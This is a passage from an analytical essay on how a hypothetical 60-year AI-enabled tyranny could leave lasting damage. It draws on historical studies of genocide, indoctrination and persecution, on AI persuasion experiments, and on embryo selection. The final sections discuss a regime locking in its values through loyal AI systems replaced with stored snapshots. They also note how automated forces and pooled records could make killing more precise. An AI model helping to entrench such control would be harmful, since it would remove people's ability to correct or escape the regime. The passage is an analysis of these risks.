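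In Russia, the damage may have grown with time. In *Social Structure and Development*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson (2011) studied places where the Holocaust had removed much of the middle class. About 67% of Russia's Jews had white-collar jobs before the war, compared with about 15% of other Russians. In the occupied areas with the largest Jewish communities, 68% of doctors were Jewish. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the Holocaust's impact on each place by the Jewish share of its 1939 population, set to zero where Germany had not occupied it. Their data covered 278 cities (76 occupied) and 48 larger districts (11 occupied).

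The average occupied city would have been an estimated 14% larger in 1989 if the Nazis had not occupied it, a much bigger difference than the murders could have caused directly. Across districts, a one-standard-deviation larger loss of the middle class was associated with wages about 9% lower in 2002 and about 5.5% more support for preserving the Soviet Union in the 1991 referendum. One possible reason is that Soviet planners based each new plan on what a place had already achieved, so a city that had lost its doctors and clerks might have received fewer of the resources that would have attracted new ones.

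The paper describes its results as correlations and the effects as surprisingly large. Places with many Jews might have differed in some other way that affected their later growth. Two checks count against this, since the places did not show different economic trends before the war, and the results were similar when occupied cities were compared only with each other. But the eleven occupied districts are all on the same side of the country, so they provide few independent cases, which is the problem Kelly raised about persistence studies in general. The study makes it plausible that removing a social class changes how a place develops, but it gives much weaker evidence about the size of the long-term difference.

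Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their results with studies of Japan and Vietnam, which found no such long-run effects from population losses in wars that killed people of all kinds.

The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within a few years of 1347. The population took much longer to recover than the 81 years in the table, partly because the plague kept returning, and many regions regained their old numbers only in the sixteenth century or later. Yet Europe's civilisation survived. The plague left the fields and most of the tools, and its deaths were spread across almost every occupation. Surviving labourers in much of western Europe earned higher wages because landowners had to compete for them.

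The Black Death is good evidence that a society can lose far more than 10% of its people and still flourish later, but weaker evidence that it could recover as well from an AI-enabled tyranny. Unlike the plague, a tyranny could target the literate and stay in power for decades to kill anyone it had missed. Surviving workers also earned more after the plague because labour was scarce. If machines did most of the work, killing 800 million people would do little to raise wages.

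### How survivors vote

A terror can also change how survivors behave, whoever the victims were. *State Repression, Exit, and Voice* (Bühler and Madestam, 2023) looks for such effects in Cambodia four decades later. The Khmer Rouge sent forced labourers to areas where rice grew well, and many of them died there, so good local rain in those years predicts more deaths. Because rain is largely a matter of luck, the study could avoid simply comparing places that the regime had singled out for political reasons.

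Communes with more killing later voted more heavily against the authoritarian party in power. Where the violence was greater by the equivalent of eight mass graves of 50 victims each, the opposition's vote share in 2013 was about 5 percentage points higher. People there also held stronger democratic values, but they trusted others less, joined fewer community organisations and avoided local officials. Bühler and Madestam's explanation is that people can vote in secret but are seen when they go to a meeting. They found similar effects in people born after the regime, perhaps because memorials and annual ceremonies keep the killings in public memory.

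The political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov studied the famine that Stalin's policies caused in Ukraine in the early 1930s in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019). They found that communities that had suffered more were more loyal to Moscow while it could still punish them, and more opposed to it when that threat weakened. A successor government should therefore be careful not to mistake obedience for agreement. Survivors of terror may want freedom more than their neighbours do but be less willing to organise for it.

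### What AI would change

By the end of 1941, about six months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the killers there had murdered perhaps 800,000 Jews, or about 4,200 a day. This took special killing units, 21 battalions of Order Police, an SS cavalry brigade and many local collaborators. At that rate, killing the 800 million people in the worked case would take more than 500 years. Killing them in 60 years would mean an average of about 36,500 deaths a day.

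A ruler with human forces needs enough people willing to carry out mass killing, and their willingness varies. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, close to 100% of Jews in the German-held areas of Russia and Poland died, compared with about 17% of Romanian Jews. Historians generally describe Romania's civil administration in occupied territory as much less eager to persecute Jews. These places differed in many other ways, so reluctance can't explain the whole gap. But an automated force would have no such reluctance unless someone had designed it to refuse orders like these.

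AI could also make the choice of victims more precise. The calibration dilemma arises because real opponents are rare, but membership of a large group is much easier to predict. If the group is 10% of the population, a system that is right 99% of the time flags 99 members and only 9 others in every thousand people. The state might not need to predict membership at all, because officials often already have the information. The Soviet census of 1939 recorded how many Jews lived in each district and what work they did. A state that had pooled its records could list people by name, and select them by occupation, relatives or beliefs as easily as by ethnicity.

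A regime that automated its work would have one less reason to keep people alive, because it would need their labour less. But forced labour has also killed many people. The Khmer Rouge wanted rice, so they forced people into camps where many died of overwork and hunger. A regime with machines to grow its food would have no economic reason to run such camps. Automation might therefore reduce deaths among people the regime wants to exploit, while reducing what it loses by killing people it doesn't want.

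Rulers who were certain of keeping power might still torture dissidents and restrict speech. 80,000 Hours considers the more hopeful argument that they would no longer have a rational reason to, but doesn't find it particularly compelling, partly because spite and fanatical ideology would remain. Caplan's view also counts against the argument. He thinks totalitarian rulers needed little of their brutality to keep power, so making them secure would remove the motive for only a little of it. Still, most rulers don't want to kill a tenth of humanity. AI would mainly make the few who do more able to carry it out.

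### Lost peoples and the word "existential"

The number of peoples that a given death toll destroys depends on who is killed. About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers each. Their speakers total fewer than 35 million, less than 5% of the deaths in the worked case. Killing one person in ten everywhere would leave nearly all of these languages with speakers, but a regime that killed as many people while targeting small peoples could end thousands of languages, even if most of its victims belonged to larger groups.

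Philosophers disagree about how to count such a loss. Bostrom's 2002 essay defined existential risk by the permanent loss of potential. It classed the genocide of a single people as "local", and said that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this callous. It argues that genocide fits Bostrom's own description of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because people who commit it want to remake the human condition permanently, by removing some ways of being human and imposing new rules on everyone who is left. The chapter quotes Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and that the concentration camps were the laboratories for testing it.

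The chapter makes a strong criticism of Bostrom's 2013 graph of world population rising through the twentieth century. Bostrom notes in the caption that two world wars and the Holocaust barely show. But a population graph can only show a fall in numbers, which is the one loss that recovers by itself. The Jewish communities of western Russia could vanish without visibly changing it.

Bostrom's definition is easier to defend than his graph. The worked case leaves 7.2 billion survivors, whose descendants might live for millions of years. If the regime had killed everyone, there would be no descendants. People deciding how much effort to put into preventing each outcome need a word for that difference, and "existential" can't mark it if it covers every genocide. The definition doesn't imply that other killings are minor, since a single murder is a terrible wrong without being existential.

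*Endgame Philosophy* also relies too much on what the killers intend. The Khmer Rouge wanted a new kind of society and had nearly four years of unchecked power to build it. Afterwards, Cambodians married and sent their children to school again, and the places with the most killing became the most opposed to authoritarian rule. The regime left fear and distrust behind, but it did not create the kind of people it wanted. Genocides have been much more effective at permanently removing ways of life than at establishing new ones. The Cathars and many Indigenous nations of the Americas no longer exist.

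So the dispute is about how much a lost people's future was worth, given that others survive. If potential means the total well-being that humanity could achieve, the survivors' descendants might still achieve nearly all of it, and even the loss of a thousand small peoples could be a small fraction of the total. If the variety of human ways of life is valuable in itself, as many people believe, each lost people lowers the value of the future for as long as humanity lasts. The loss is also permanent and could easily not have happened, so on this view it meets all three conditions of persistent path-dependence. To reach Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe, it would still have to remove at least half of the future's expected value.

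## Values taught by schooling, propaganda and fear

The Khmer Rouge failed to create the new kind of person they wanted, but they held power for less than four years. A regime that lasts 60 years can raise a generation of children and then their children. After it falls, many people in both generations may still believe what it taught, even though nobody is forcing them to.

Taught values can outlast a regime in three ways. People raised under it may keep its values for life. They may pass those values on to children who never lived under it. A community may also keep a view because almost everyone there holds it, and people who disagree lose friends or customers. None of this makes taught values permanent, whereas designed preferences might be. How long taught values last depends mostly on how much each generation adopts from the one before.

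### A simple model of fading values

The transmission rate is the share of a group's difference in values that passes from one generation to the next. Suppose that when the regime falls, 50% of people think it is honourable to inform on a neighbour, compared with 10% on the comparison course. With a transmission rate of one half, this difference of 40 percentage points shrinks to 20 points among their children, 10 among their grandchildren and 5 among their great-grandchildren. The share of the original difference that remains after *n* generations is the transmission rate to the power *n*, so in this example 12.5% remains after three generations.

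If a generation is 30 years, a rate of one half means the gap halves every 30 years, like the fading gap whose total loss was only 17 years of normal value. Higher rates give very different results.

| Transmission rate | Left after 3 generations | Left after 10 generations | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | under 0.001% | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 30 years |
| 0.75 | 42% | 5.6% | 72 years |
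| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 197 years |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | about 2,070 years |

The rate covers everything that makes children resemble the previous generation, including the influence of parents, teachers and neighbours. The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, and conformity can make that assumption badly wrong.

If each child listened to three randomly chosen adults and adopted the majority view, a regime's view held by 40% of adults would be held by about 35% of their children, 28% of the next generation and 20% of the one after. If 60% of adults held it, the figures would be 65%, 72% and 80%. A view that the regime had pushed past 50% would therefore keep spreading after the fall, even if nobody promoted it. Real children don't follow such a simple rule, and they also learn from what they read. But a regime that has convinced 60% of its people might leave a far more durable legacy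 than one that has convinced 40%.

### Germans who were children under the Nazis

Nazi Germany is a good test of whether childhood indoctrination lasts, because the regime put so much effort into it. The official handbook for teaching the Hitler Youth devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) gives the example of a school mathematics exercise that stated the number of Jews in Germany and asked pupils what percentage of the population were "aliens".

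Voigtländer and Voth's *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015) bases its main study on the German General Social Survey, which asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample was about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 4% of all respondents met that test.

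About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. After adjusting for education and other personal characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. They were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended, so some of them gave these answers 61 years after their Nazi schooling had stopped.

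People born in the 1920s were on average more hostile to Jews than normal, and the women among them were more likely to be committed anti-Semites. The men were not, although they had spent longer in Nazi schools and so might be expected to be at least as extreme. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and did not live to answer the survey. They found that fewer men of that age had survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity, which supports this explanation.

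It is harder to say which part of Nazi rule made children of the 1930s more anti-Semitic. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its children became. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute the effect to schools and youth organisations. That is plausible, but they inferred it by elimination, because Nazi schooling reached every town and there were none without it to compare. These children also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, which may have affected their views in other ways.

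Nazi indoctrination worked best where it agreed with what people already believed. Several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood in German elections between 1890 and 1912. About a century later, a little over 2% of respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third of places where those parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. The extra anti-Semitism of people born in the 1930s was also concentrated in places where those parties had done well.

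Claims about such long-lived local cultures are contested. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) re-examine a different study by Voigtländer and Voth, which traced anti-Semitic violence in Nazi Germany to the Middle Ages, and they consider research of this kind open to criticism. That criticism applies less to the peak among people born in the 1930s, because that peak was found by comparing people of different ages, not by linking distant periods.

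The share of committed anti-Semites fell to around 3% among Germans born after 1950, which is more encouraging for a successor government. If both groups would have had the same share without Nazi rule, the transmission rate for this extreme view was at most about 0.3. This estimate is crude because the two groups aren't simply parents and their children, and anti-Semitism was declining in general.

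*(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth 2012), an earlier paper on the same surveys, presents evidence that parents passed some of this prejudice on to their children. The later paper adds that towns where people born in the 1930s were unusually extreme also had more anti-Semitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975. This held after allowing for how those towns had voted before 1914, so the views of the 1930s generation seem to have kept prejudice somewhat higher than local tradition alone would have.

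West Germany also had close to the best conditions for Nazi teaching to fade. The regime had lost a war and ruined the country, the Allies tried to re-educate the population, and open anti-Semitism became disreputable. A regime that fell because its rulers quarrelled might leave its subjects with a much better opinion of what it taught.

### East Germans after reunification

Support for redistribution and state intervention, a milder value, faded much more slowly among East Germans. They lived under communism for up to 45 years and then joined a larger country with different institutions. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) found that they wanted more of both than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. But it was shrinking, and the paper estimated that it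 would disappear within one to two generations. The version published in 2007 forecast 20 to 40 years, assuming that opinions kept converging at the same speed.

In 1997, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people over many years, asked who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. People who had lived in the East before reunification were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say this was only or mostly the state's job. By 2002 the gaps had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, only the gap on unemployment had narrowed significantly since 2002.

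Most of the convergence between East and West after 2002 happened because older people left the sample and younger ones took their place. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, East and West did not converge significantly in that period on any of the five questions. On unemployment, the gap fell by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full sample, but by only 0.5 among those who answered every time.

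If each gap kept closing at its average rate from 2002 to 2017, East and West would agree about support for the unemployed by 2025. Agreement about the sick would take 98 years from 2017, agreement about the old 144 years, and agreement about people who need care 208 years. The gap on support for families was no longer closing, so no date can be extrapolated. These projections deserve little trust. The one for the sick, for example, rests on a fall of 1.5 points in 15 years, which left a gap of 9.8 points in 2017, and a fall that small could easily be chance. The figures do show that the first few years after reunification were a bad guide to the next fifteen. A successor government that measured opinion soon after the fall could likewise misjudge how it would change later.

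In the figures for the sick, the gap shrank from 11.3 points to 9.8 in 15 years, keeping about 87% of its size. At that rate, 75% of it would remain after one 30-year generation and 42% after three generations. This is a rough calculation from one question, but 75% per generation is well above the rate of one half that makes legacies look short.

Children born after reunification provide a more direct test because they never lived under communism. The 2017 survey included about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one East German parent were estimated to lean more towards the state on all five questions, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, one of them just at the 10% level. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference once researchers accounted for the parents. Parents therefore seem to have mattered more than schools or neighbours,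 but the evidence is only moderate because the sample was small and the results were uneven.

The convergence that did happen came partly from West Germans, who became more favourable to state support on all five questions between 1997 and 2017. A gap can therefore close because people outside the former regime move towards the views of those who lived under it, which most people wouldn't call a recovery.

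#### Was communism the cause?

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) argue in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that East and West Germans were never comparable groups. The regions that became East and West Germany already differed in many social and economic characteristics before the Second World War. The war and the occupying armies then affected them differently. About a fifth of the East German population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed. If many of those who left disliked state control, the remaining population would have favoured it more, even if communism had persuaded nobody.

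Researchers who defend the original finding reply that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under communism, and that individual East Germans moved closer to West German opinion after reunification. A fixed difference between the regions would not produce that change.

The comparison of age groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Older East Germans had lived under communism longer, but they were also the most likely to have grown up with any prewar regional culture, and their generation had the most adults who could choose to flee. Both of Becker and colleagues' main alternative explanations would therefore also produce a larger gap among the old. The changes in individuals are better evidence. They suggest that the system people live under affects what they want from the state, but they don't show how much of the original gap communism caused.

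Unemployment after reunification also complicates the estimates. The first survey was in 1997, by which time many East Germans had lost jobs in the sudden change to a market economy. Allowing for unemployment in each state reduces the estimated effect of having lived in the East by roughly a quarter to a third. This is a problem for studying communist schooling, but it matters less for assessing a fallen regime's legacy, because the regime also caused the hardship that resulted from its economy's collapse.

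People in many countries that were never communist want a generous welfare state, and wanting one isn't a moral failing. The German case is useful mainly because it shows how slowly an ordinary political value changes, even with free speech, a common government and a much larger population next door that holds a different view.

### Fear and distrust in Spain

Persecution can also teach people to distrust each other, as it seems to have done in Cambodia, and the distrust may last even if they never accept the persecutor's beliefs. The Spanish Inquisition may be an example over a much longer period.

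The Inquisition tried people for departing from Catholic doctrine between 1478 and 1834. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, gathered records of 67,521 trials and estimated that there were about 136,000 in all, or only about 380 a year across Spain. An ordinary person was therefore unlikely to face one. But trials began with secret denunciations, and the main evidence usually came from the accused's relatives and acquaintances. The tribunals announced sentences at large public ceremonies. Anyone could see what a careless remark might lead to, and that someone they knew would probably be the one to report it.

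Drelichman and colleagues measured persecution in each Spanish municipality by the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. They compared this with schooling, trust and income today. Good local income figures are scarce in Spain, so they estimated each place's income from the brightness of its lights at night. In places with no recorded persecution, the median income is €19,450 a head. Where the Inquisition was active in more than three years out of four, it is below €18,000. People in heavily persecuted places also trust others less, have less education and are more religious. Drelichman and colleagues calculate that Spain's output would be 4.1% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed.

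One reason for caution is that persecution was heavier in the south, which is poorer than the north for many other reasons. Drelichman and colleagues allow for region and tribunal, compare closely matched places, and use old records of wealth and religiosity to argue that the Inquisition hadn't singled out places that were already poor or devout. This makes the result more credible, but neighbouring towns still share much of their history, so Kelly's criticism of persistence studies may apply too. Just over half of municipalities have no recorded trials, and in some of them the records may be lost. Official income estimates, which cover only 36% of municipalities, show the same pattern but less precisely.

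The transmission model gives another reason for caution. The Inquisition ended about 190 years ago, or roughly six generations. If each generation passed on half of any original difference, only 1.6% of it would remain. Today's income gap of about 7% would then have to be what is left of a gap of more than 400%, which is impossible. So if the Inquisition caused the gap, either distrust passes between generations at a much higher rate, or something else kept the effect going. For example, a town with poor schools may produce parents who don't demand better ones. It is also possible that much of the correlation has another cause.

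Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from 356 years of persecution, and a 60-year regime might leave less behind. A state that uses AI to listen to everyone directly doesn't need informers, so its subjects might end up trusting their neighbours more than Spaniards or East Germans did. But the regime could still want people to denounce each other, because people who distrust each other find it hard to organise.

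### What Chinese families kept

Families can preserve older values under a regime, just as they can preserve the regime's own values after it falls. China's rulers tried hard to prevent this. In the Communist Revolution of the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, they aimed to end inequality in wealth and education, stop families from passing on their advantages, and remove cultural differences from the population.

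*Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, uses newly digitised archives, modern household surveys and census data to test whether this worked. In the short run it did, and the population became more alike economically and culturally. But the old pattern of inequality has since returned, and the grandchildren of the pre-revolution elite now earn 17% more than those of other families.

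An income gap is only indirect evidence about values, because families can also hand down skills and useful contacts. Still, the state had taken away most of what rich families could easily give their children, and they passed something on anyway. A regime that seems to have made everyone the same may only have made them behave the same, and differences hidden for decades may reappear once the pressure stops.

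The Chinese case therefore suggests that a few decades of indoctrination need not erase everything that came before. A successor may not be able to erase the regime's own teaching quickly either, since families can shelter it in the same way. Elite families under Mao had two advantages that people in the worked case might lack. Most grandparents had been adults before the revolution and could describe life before it to their grandchildren, and the state couldn't listen to every conversation at home. If an AI system could, parents might be afraid to tell their children the truth, particularly if the children talked to the same system at school.

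### What AI persuasion might add

There is good evidence that language models can change people's minds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a model about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced that belief by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Among the participants they surveyed again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more effective, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference.

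These results don't show that AI could indoctrinate a population permanently. Suppose that one conversation a month shifts someone's opinion by one unit, and that 40% of any shift survives each month. The total shift would level off at about 1.7 units, and 94% of it would be gone three months after the last conversation. Real forgetting probably slows down with time, so this example probably understates how long persuasion lasts. But if a tyranny's influence on opinion faded this way, little of it would remain a few months after the regime fell.

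The effects of Nazi schooling didn't fade that fast. The most obvious difference is that the adults in the experiments had one or two conversations and then went back to a free society, where they could hear the other side. A child under a tyranny would hear the same message every day from people he depended on, and would see what happened to anyone who disagreed. The model in the conspiracy study was also arguing for something true, so people who checked its claims afterwards would usually have found support for them. A regime can make false claims pass such checks while it controls the evidence, but not after it has fallen.

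AI might matter more as a teacher than as a propagandist. If Voigtländer and Voth are right that schools and youth groups did more than radio and cinema, a system that taught every child for years would resemble the more effective methods. It could detect a pupil's doubts and answer them patiently, which a Nazi schoolteacher with forty pupils had little time to do. Knowing each child's beliefs might also help it work everywhere, since Nazi teaching worked best where it confirmed existing beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' weak results for tailored arguments are a reason for doubt, although they come from one-off political conversations rather than years of teaching.

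A state could also use AI to exploit conformity by filling online discussions with artificial people. A view held by 30% of people could then look as if 70% held it, and some real people would adopt it. Real support might grow large enough to sustain itself. If it didn't, the end of the regime could reveal that most people had privately disagreed, and the view might collapse within weeks. Researchers haven't tested either possibility over anything like 60 years, and no ethical experiment could.

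### After 60 years

In the worked case, the invented regime rules for 60 years. When it falls, everyone under 60 was born under it, and only people aged 78 or older were adults before it took power. Today about 2% of the world's people are 80 or older. An ageing population would have a larger share, unless the regime had killed people for what they remembered.

In Germany in 1945, by contrast, everyone over 30 had been an adult before Hitler came to power. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, was already 57 in 1933 and had been mayor of Cologne for more than fifteen years. In the worked case, someone with the same experience before the regime took power would be 117 when it fell. The successors would have to rebuild free institutions without colleagues who had ever worked in one. Their teachers, and their teachers' teachers, would have learned their subjects from the regime.

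The survivors of a world regime would also have no equivalent of West Germany to join. East Germans joined a country whose people could show them a different way of living, and opinion still converged slowly. The survivors would have only what families had quietly passed on and any old books and films the regime had kept. Their opinions might move in some other direction rather than back towards the comparison course. The rates from Germany are therefore probably too low for the worked case, though nobody knows by how much.

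When the tyranny falls, the difference in values may turn out to be smaller than it looked, because many people will have professed beliefs out of fear and can drop them at once. Officials who praised communism in the summer of 1989 were often calling themselves democrats by the following spring.

If, at the fall, taught values make a year 10% less valuable than it would be on the comparison course, the total loss in years of normal value is 0.1 × 30 ÷ −ln(transmission rate). That is about 4 years at a transmission rate of one half, 10 years at 0.75, 28 years at 0.9 and 300 years at 0.99. All of these are tiny compared with a future of a million years. For taught values to do damage on that scale by themselves, conformity would have to hold them in place indefinitely, or the transmission rate would have to be extremely close to one. None of the historical cases clearly shows either.

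Values that eventually fade can still cause permanent damage if people act on them first. If each generation passes on 75% of the original difference in values, more than half of it remains in the grandchildren of the people who saw the regime fall. Those first generations would write constitutions and decide what kinds of minds anyone may create. They could make choices that their descendants regret but cannot reverse.

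## Values built into people and machines

Taught values fade because every child has to learn them, and some don't. If a ruler could choose what children would want, passing on values would depend much less on learning. The transmission rate might then be 0.99 or higher, compared with 0.75 or lower in the rough German estimates.

When the rate is close to one, small changes in it have large effects. At a rate of 0.99, 37% of the original difference remains after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, but almost nothing remains after 1,000 generations. For half the difference to survive a million years, the rate would have to be about 0.99998, a loss of only one part in 48,000 per generation. Parents and schools have never come near that rate, but computers copying files far exceed it.

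If the regime's values again make a year 10% less valuable when the regime falls, the total loss over the next million years rises from about 300 years of normal value at 0.99 to about 72,000 years at 0.99998.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes several ways people might get rates this high. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task as well as a human, arrives within our lifetimes and greatly speeds up all other invention. Without that, most of what follows is a long way off for humans, though some of it is much closer for machines.

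### Choosing what children will want

To choose a child's preferences genetically, a regime would need to know which genetic variants affect them and be able to select or write those variants. Clinics can already select variants to a limited extent. A couple using in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and pick one by its polygenic score, a prediction that adds up many small genetic effects. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) notes that parents can already buy such tests to look for "intelligent" children. But professional societies have warned that the method isn't ready for fertility clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

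Political attitudes are partly heritable, meaning that a share of the differences between people in a population goes with differences in their genes. *Political Attitude and Fertility* gives a range of 0.30 to 0.64 for that share, from twin studies in several cultures. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes research in which genes seemed to make no difference to conservatism before the age of 20 and a substantial difference afterwards. One explanation, from *Great minds think different*, is that young adults who leave home can look for surroundings that suit their dispositions. A regime that selected embryos for obedience might therefore have to wait 20 years to find out whether it had worked, and could try about three times in 60 years.

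It is also much easier to know that genes matter than to know which ones do. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* reports on a study of people's number of sexual partners, which partly reflects their preferences. The measured genetic variants accounted for about 13% of the differences between people, but a polygenic score predicted only 0.8%. Such a score may partly reflect upbringing or ancestry rather than biology, so *Personality Genomics* recommends comparing siblings.

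By a rough calculation, a regime could do little with a score that weak. If it explained 0.8% of the differences in deference to authority, and every couple had to pick the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the average child would be about 0.1 standard deviations more deferential. If half of all unselected people would obey some order, about 54% of the selected ones would. Even if geneticists could predict everything heritable about a trait with a heritability of 0.5, only 78% would obey.

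These estimates are generous. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The embryo that parents choose may also never be born, and *PEStimate* says earlier predictions of the benefits of screening ignored this. Editing genes directly would allow larger changes, but a personality trait probably involves thousands of genetic variants. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twins born in 2018, he tried to change only one gene.

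A regime that lasted longer could do more by ordinary selective breeding. In Siberia, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred foxes for tameness from 1959, and after ten generations 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. Ten human generations would take about 300 years.

No gene could make someone loyal to a particular ruler, because genes can't encode who he is. At best, a regime could breed people who tended to defer to whoever was in charge, and after the fall they would presumably defer to the successors. That might help the new government in its first years, but it would also make it easier to establish another tyranny.

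Even a small change of this kind, such as a shift of 0.1 standard deviations across the whole population, could persist for thousands of years. A taught value fades when children don't learn it, but a genetic variant that has become more common stays common until something selects against it. Marriage spreads variants around without making them rarer. Whether the change did any harm would depend on the culture, since deferential people can live under good institutions as well as bad ones.

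### Changing one's own mind

People already change their own preferences, but clumsily, by finding new friends, reading different things, meditating or taking drugs. Medicine sometimes accidentally changes what people want, though no drug makes anyone support a particular party. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers, and many lose the urge when their doctor lowers the dose.

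Installing a specific belief in someone would require knowing how their brain stores beliefs and altering the right cells without disturbing the others. The closest result so far is from a 2013 experiment in which Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues gave mice electric shocks while using light to reactivate neurons that had been active earlier in a different box. The mice then feared that other box, where nothing bad had happened to them. The experiment required genetically altered neurons and optical fibres in the brain, and it produced only a simple fear. Most brain implants that scientists are developing for paralysed people read signals, so that someone can move a cursor by thinking. A political conviction probably involves far more of the brain than a mouse's fear of a box, and nobody knows how to find one.

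The beliefs of a digital person, meaning a human mind running on a computer, would be easier to change because an engineer could edit the data that stored them. Nobody is close to making a digital person. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone would not produce a working mind.

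If strong self-modification became possible, many people might want it. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence, and a political extremist who makes his support for his party permanent to prove his loyalty. He also expects social pressure on everyone else to make themselves incapable of holding views their community finds abhorrent. An AI-enabled ruler who still needed a few human officials would have an obvious reason to require them to undergo the procedure.

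### Preferences that protect themselves

People will resist losing a preference if it includes a wish to keep having it. MacAskill's example is someone who wants to obey a favoured religious teacher and also wants to go on wanting this. If a doctor offered him a safe, free treatment that would end his devotion, he would judge the offer by what he wants now and refuse, because the treatment would lead him to stop obeying the teacher. Learning who gave him this preference, and why, would not necessarily change his answer.

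Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children, even if it promised an easier life, and nobody thinks they are reasoning badly. So a successor government can't identify the values the regime instilled just by finding people who refuse to be changed.

People who want to keep a conviction often lose it anyway. Many monks have sincerely taken vows for life and later left. They could avoid certain books and friends, but they couldn't remove their own capacity to doubt, as someone with the technology to alter his own mind could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such a person might also resolve never to undo the change, and might modify his children's beliefs too. If each generation did the same, nearly every child would inherit the conviction with no government enforcing it.

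### Rulers and supporters who do not age

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. The German surveys fit this fairly well. Most of the convergence between East and West after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, and it might not have happened if nobody had aged or died.

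An ageless ruler is therefore only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part, since he loses most of his influence when he loses power, while his supporters remain. If their yearly risk of death were 1 in 2,000, about that of a young adult in a safe, rich country, half of them would still be alive nearly 1,400 years after the fall. Forgetting and persuasion could still change their minds, but generational turnover would no longer help.

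No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but the longest human life on record, at 122 years, ended in 1997.

A ruler might keep ruling after his death through digital copies of himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Uploading is still remote, judging by the fruit fly work, but imitation has begun. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had language models answer a standard social survey on their behalf. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This accuracy is impressive for a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that an imitation would make the same decisions as the person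 in a crisis.

### AI systems that outlive their makers

MacAskill expects most of the beings that people create in future to be AI systems, and their makers will be able to choose what they prefer. A regime could create a huge population of them that sincerely approved of it, but it would have to solve the alignment problem well enough to know what it had made. Developers can already train a language model to express chosen opinions, but they can't yet guarantee how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. Nobody knows whether such systems have experiences. If they don't, they are part of the regime's equipment, but if they do, its fall leaves behind an enormous number of minds that are content because it designed them to be.

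A regime can also preserve its values by storing a copy of an AI system that holds them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to scripture and constitutions, which have helped religions and political institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. Readers disagree about what a text means, but a stored AI system could answer questions about its own intentions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

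AGI systems, like humans, might hold their values as a loose mixture of habits and intuitions, in which case new experiences could gradually shift them. A regime could prevent this by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal system and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies before their values had time to change. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid any line of thought that might lead to doubt, and in the extreme case stop philosophy altogether.

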